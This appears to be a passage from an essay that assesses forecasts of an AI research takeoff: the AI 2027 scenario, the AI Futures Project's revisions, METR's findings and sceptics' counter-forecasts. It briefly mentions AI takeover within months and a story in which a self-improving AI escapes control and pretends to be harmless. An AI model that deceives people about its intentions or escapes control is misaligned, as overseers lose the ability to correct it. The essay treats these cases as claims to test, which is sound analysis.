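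By August 2026 the forecasters themselves thought that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore adds two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The project gives the second the most weight, and its simple version needs only three numbers:

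months to full automation = T × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

U₀ is how many times faster AI makes programmers today, and U₁ is the speed-up at which a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. T is the number of months it takes for the gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, to double. Kokotajlo's central guesses were U₀ = 2, U₁ = 20 and T = 5. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings.

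| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Time to a speed-up of 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, after a correction for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo thinks the employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. He treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because it comes from a METR study that probably missed many of the people who benefit most. These inputs are all fairly reasonable, but choosing between them moves the date by two and a half years. The forecast passes the second test mainly because the team publishes its inputs, so anyone can see how much they affect the date.

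### How the predictions have done

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an early and favourable review by an outsider, found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, which it described as one month behind. But the scenario was only six months old at the time, so a month's delay means events were moving at about five sixths of the predicted pace.

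In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario. They found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they thought this a worse guide. One clear miss was SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, where they had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025. By August 2026 the project had raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70% to 90% of that predicted.

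The August update also covers the story's politics. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. The mid-2026 section has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring compute, but there was no sign of that. The scenario also has OpenBrain secure against criminal hackers and its own disgruntled employees by then. The forecasters don't think Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level, because neither is yet secure against today's AI agents. They think their biggest error was expecting much more public attention to AI, although they wonder whether they picked the wrong survey to measure it.

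These grades are good evidence that the team understands the AI industry, but much weaker evidence for a takeoff. The early predictions mostly extended existing trends in benchmark scores, revenue and data centres, which could have continued as predicted without any feedback loop.

Grading by pace is also rather forgiving, because it assumes that events are following the scenario's route and measures only their speed. At 65% of the pace, the takeoff of 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A 20% pace would delay it by years, but no pace would show that the route was wrong. *AI 2027* is therefore weakest on the fourth test. It has offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which invites disagreement but doesn't specify what result would show that its own scenario was wrong.

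*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* shows a better way to grade forecasts, because it states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. It examines a 2024 essay that also predicted general AI by 2027, and finds three of the major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and the other four still undecided. The wrong one was that models with freely available weights would fade away.

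### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast often. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again.

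*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the most recent forecast, came out on 10 November, five days after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It focuses on the "superhuman AI researcher", a milestone reached roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. It also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

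| Date of forecast | Main forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for general AI, but it will probably come later |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes 3 to 5 years later than the old model said |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
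| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027; top-expert-dominating AI has a 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

It is a good sign that the forecast has moved in both directions, since people defending a fixed conclusion usually find that new evidence supports it. But a forecast that moves by years within twelve months was never very precise, and the last revision is more confident than its evidence justifies. Lifland and colleagues say the largest single influence was METR's report, which covers only one company and relies on evidence that outsiders can't see much of.

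The project's own model did not predict anything like METR's result. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, and even the most aggressive version of their August model gave this less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That date comes from a small share of the simulations, which they had considered very unlikely three months earlier, and they have not settled why the model was wrong.

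They also tried simpler methods, most of which extend a recent trend linearly or exponentially. These give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The last two updates are oddly inconsistent. According to the August update, AI's effect on research speed was growing far more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted, but the November update put it five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution rose sharply within three months or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

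According to the November forecast, by January 2028 a laboratory should have an AI system that makes its human researchers dispensable. This will be hard to verify, because no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to find out. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a pause would leave it untested.

### The analogy, and a story with no numbers

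The horse-breeding analogy also has a mechanism of sorts, which is that improving a method only gives better results of the same kind. But it includes no quantities or dates. Doctorow asks people who invest heavily in AI how they would know when they had lost. One could fairly ask him the same question, since he has never named an observation that would make him give up the analogy.

People who use the horse-breeding analogy could answer this question by making a testable prediction. Someone who thinks statistical learning can't lead to comprehension might predict that, by the end of 2028, no system descended from language models will succeed in half its attempts at the research projects in FrontierPhysics. GPT-6 Astra currently succeeds in at most 27%. A system that reached half would be strong evidence against that view, and if none did, the sceptic would deserve some credit. But no test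 result could refute a critic who means only that such a system would not be conscious.

Other sceptics have made claims that could be proved wrong. In 2025, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked *AI 2027* and other short forecasts. A note added to the post in 2026 reads, "It looks like I was wrong!" Ajeya Cotra, who has been too cautious more than once, scored ten of her forecasts for 2026 five months early in *Hurtling through 2026*. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She first thought this forecast had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous when she looked closely.

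In one kind of takeoff story told in films and on social media, a laboratory's AI learns to improve itself, each version builds a better one, and soon nobody can control it. This is Good's mechanism without any of the quantities that determine whether it works. "Soon" could mean a week or twenty years, so reaching 2030 without a takeoff would not count against the story. If the storyteller adds that a dangerous AI would pretend to be harmless, harmless behaviour would not count against it either.

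| Test | *AI 2027* | Horse-breeding analogy | Story with no numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | AI takes over programming, then research | A method only gives more of the same | AI improves itself |
| Numbers with ranges | Yes, though a few guesses drive the dates | No | No |
| Dated predictions | Many | No | No |
| A result that would refute it | Only missed dates | None named | None named |
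| Revision when wrong | Several times, in both directions | No visible change since 2020 | None |

The horse-breeding analogy and the story have the same flaws, so neither is a reason to believe or disbelieve in a takeoff. *AI 2027* does much better on these points, so it is worth checking, though it could still be completely wrong about 2027.

AI companies' own forecasts deserve the same treatment. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but finds it too imprecise and asks for intermediate predictions. The post works out what would have to happen first and concludes that the forecast probably won't come true.

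### How far apart the forecasts are

Most forecasts predict when AI will reach some level, not how fast a takeoff would be. Two people can both expect superintelligence in 2032 even if one expects a sudden change that year and the other a gradual one starting now. To estimate the speed, a forecaster has to date two milestones and calculate the time between them.

Few surveys include direct questions about speed. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration before 2029. Progress that took a year between 2018 and 2024 would have to take four months, and that pace would have to last for two years. METR measures progress in "effective compute", or how many times more compute developers would have needed to match a newer model using an older model's algorithms. The definition is clear, but it combines better algorithms with higher spending. A company could therefore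 reach the threshold partly by buying more chips, without any feedback loop.

Surveys about shorter-term progress are more common, and people can check the forecasts sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines one that the AI Digest ran for 2025, partly to see whether the world was moving towards something like *AI 2027*.

Individual forecasters differ widely. In February, Kokotajlo expected about a year between full automation of coding and superintelligence, and Lifland about two. Brendan Halstead, who joined their August forecast, also allowed for delays that no model includes. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months for the stage from automated coding to top-expert-dominating AI. In most simulations, he capped that stage at two, five or ten years, because AI would also speed up chip production.

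Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects reactions to METR's report. The table gives some of them, along with Tadepalli's, which came out four days later:

| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | AI could take over within 6 to 12 months |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Less than a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but not much less |
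| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Karthik Tadepalli | Superintelligence is unlikely in 2027 |

Christiano's position is the most striking because he was the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff. But his old forecast was about whether ability would jump, so it is compatible with very fast continuous progress. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He also complains that METR's report shouldn't have surprised anyone who believed what the companies had been saying. These forecasters read one another's work and were reacting to the same report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

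Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI has taken over AI research. Williams separates three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings bear only on the first. Many sceptics expect superintelligence to follow slowly because laboratories lack data from fields outside AI research, and a faster pace at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds about that. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's conclusions in an earlier post but says he has become less comfortable with that position, so he also passes the fifth test.

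### Observations that would matter most

A few results would move a fair-minded reader a long way, whichever side they started on.

| Observation | Which way it points | Does anyone publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up while all compute stays fixed | Towards a takeoff | No; METR's estimate for Anthropic comes closest |
| r, the returns to research, is clearly above 1 | Towards | Outside economists do, with wide ranges |
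| r is clearly below 1 | Against lasting acceleration | As above |
| AI completes research from question to result without people | Towards | Partly, in public tests and company reports |
| Gains stall when a laboratory caps compute for experiments | Against | No |
| Several model generations in a row barely improve | Against | Yes, for released models |

METR's result does not amount to the first observation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments was probably part of the cause. A laboratory can increase its experiment compute by buying chips or by taking them from other uses. If that compute did contribute, some of the acceleration would end once the laboratory could get no more chips.

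Similar doubts apply to the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses that Anthropic trained it with about 10²⁷ calculations. That is roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend, but it might have been above Anthropic's own. If so, later models might return to a slower pace of improvement.

A laboratory could test for the experiment bottleneck fairly easily by giving some teams ten times as many AI researchers as others, with the same number of chips, and comparing their progress after six months. If the extra AI researchers achieved almost nothing, a software-only takeoff would look much less likely. The test would also provide better data for estimating r than the historical record does. Outsiders would need to know how the laboratory had divided its compute, and the AI Futures Project proposed this November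 that laboratories disclose that information in a form others can verify.

Research done without people is easier to observe from outside, but it has to be judged by the right standard. An agent would meet that standard if it picked a worthwhile question, changed direction when its first approach failed and produced a result that specialists used, but not if it only improved a score on a problem somebody else had chosen. Anthropic reported no fully autonomous work in August. A company can also set a threshold before it has the results, which makes it harder to change the standard later. People may still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

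A plateau is the easiest observation for outsiders to check, but one disappointing model, such as GPT-4.5, is not a plateau. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a better way to look for a change of pace. It fits several curves to past results, including a straight line and one that accelerates without limit, and compares how well each predicts results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which human researchers had invented. The same method would detect a slowdown after a few weak generations, though only in models that companies release.

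### How much one result should change your mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its simplest form, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely you thought a claim was before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are how likely you should think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

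Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to a fast takeoff starting before 2031, which is odds of 1 to 4. A laboratory then announces that it will keep all its research compute fixed for a year and report whether progress doubles in speed. The reader thinks there is a 60% chance of a doubling if a fast takeoff is coming. If it isn't, the chance is 15%, because a lucky discovery could have the same effect. (All these numbers are invented.)

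Anyone who would raise their estimate of a fast takeoff if progress doubled in speed has to lower it if progress doesn't. If progress doubles in speed, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 15 = 4, which moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:1 and raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 50%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40 ÷ 85, or about 0.47, and the probability falls from 20% to about 10.5%.

A reader can easily count the same evidence several times. Three independent results as strong as this one would raise the reader's probability from 20% to 94%. In August, Kokotajlo became more confident because time horizons, revenue and programmers' speed-ups all gave him nearly the same date for full automation of coding. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its authors may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. Together, the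 three methods are therefore stronger evidence than one alone, but much weaker than three independent results.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which claim the reader doubts. Someone who doubted that AI could speed up AI research should have changed their odds a lot after METR's report. Someone who already accepted that, but doubts that the gains will spread to fields where nobody can check the answer, should barely change theirs, because the ratio for that claim is close to 1.
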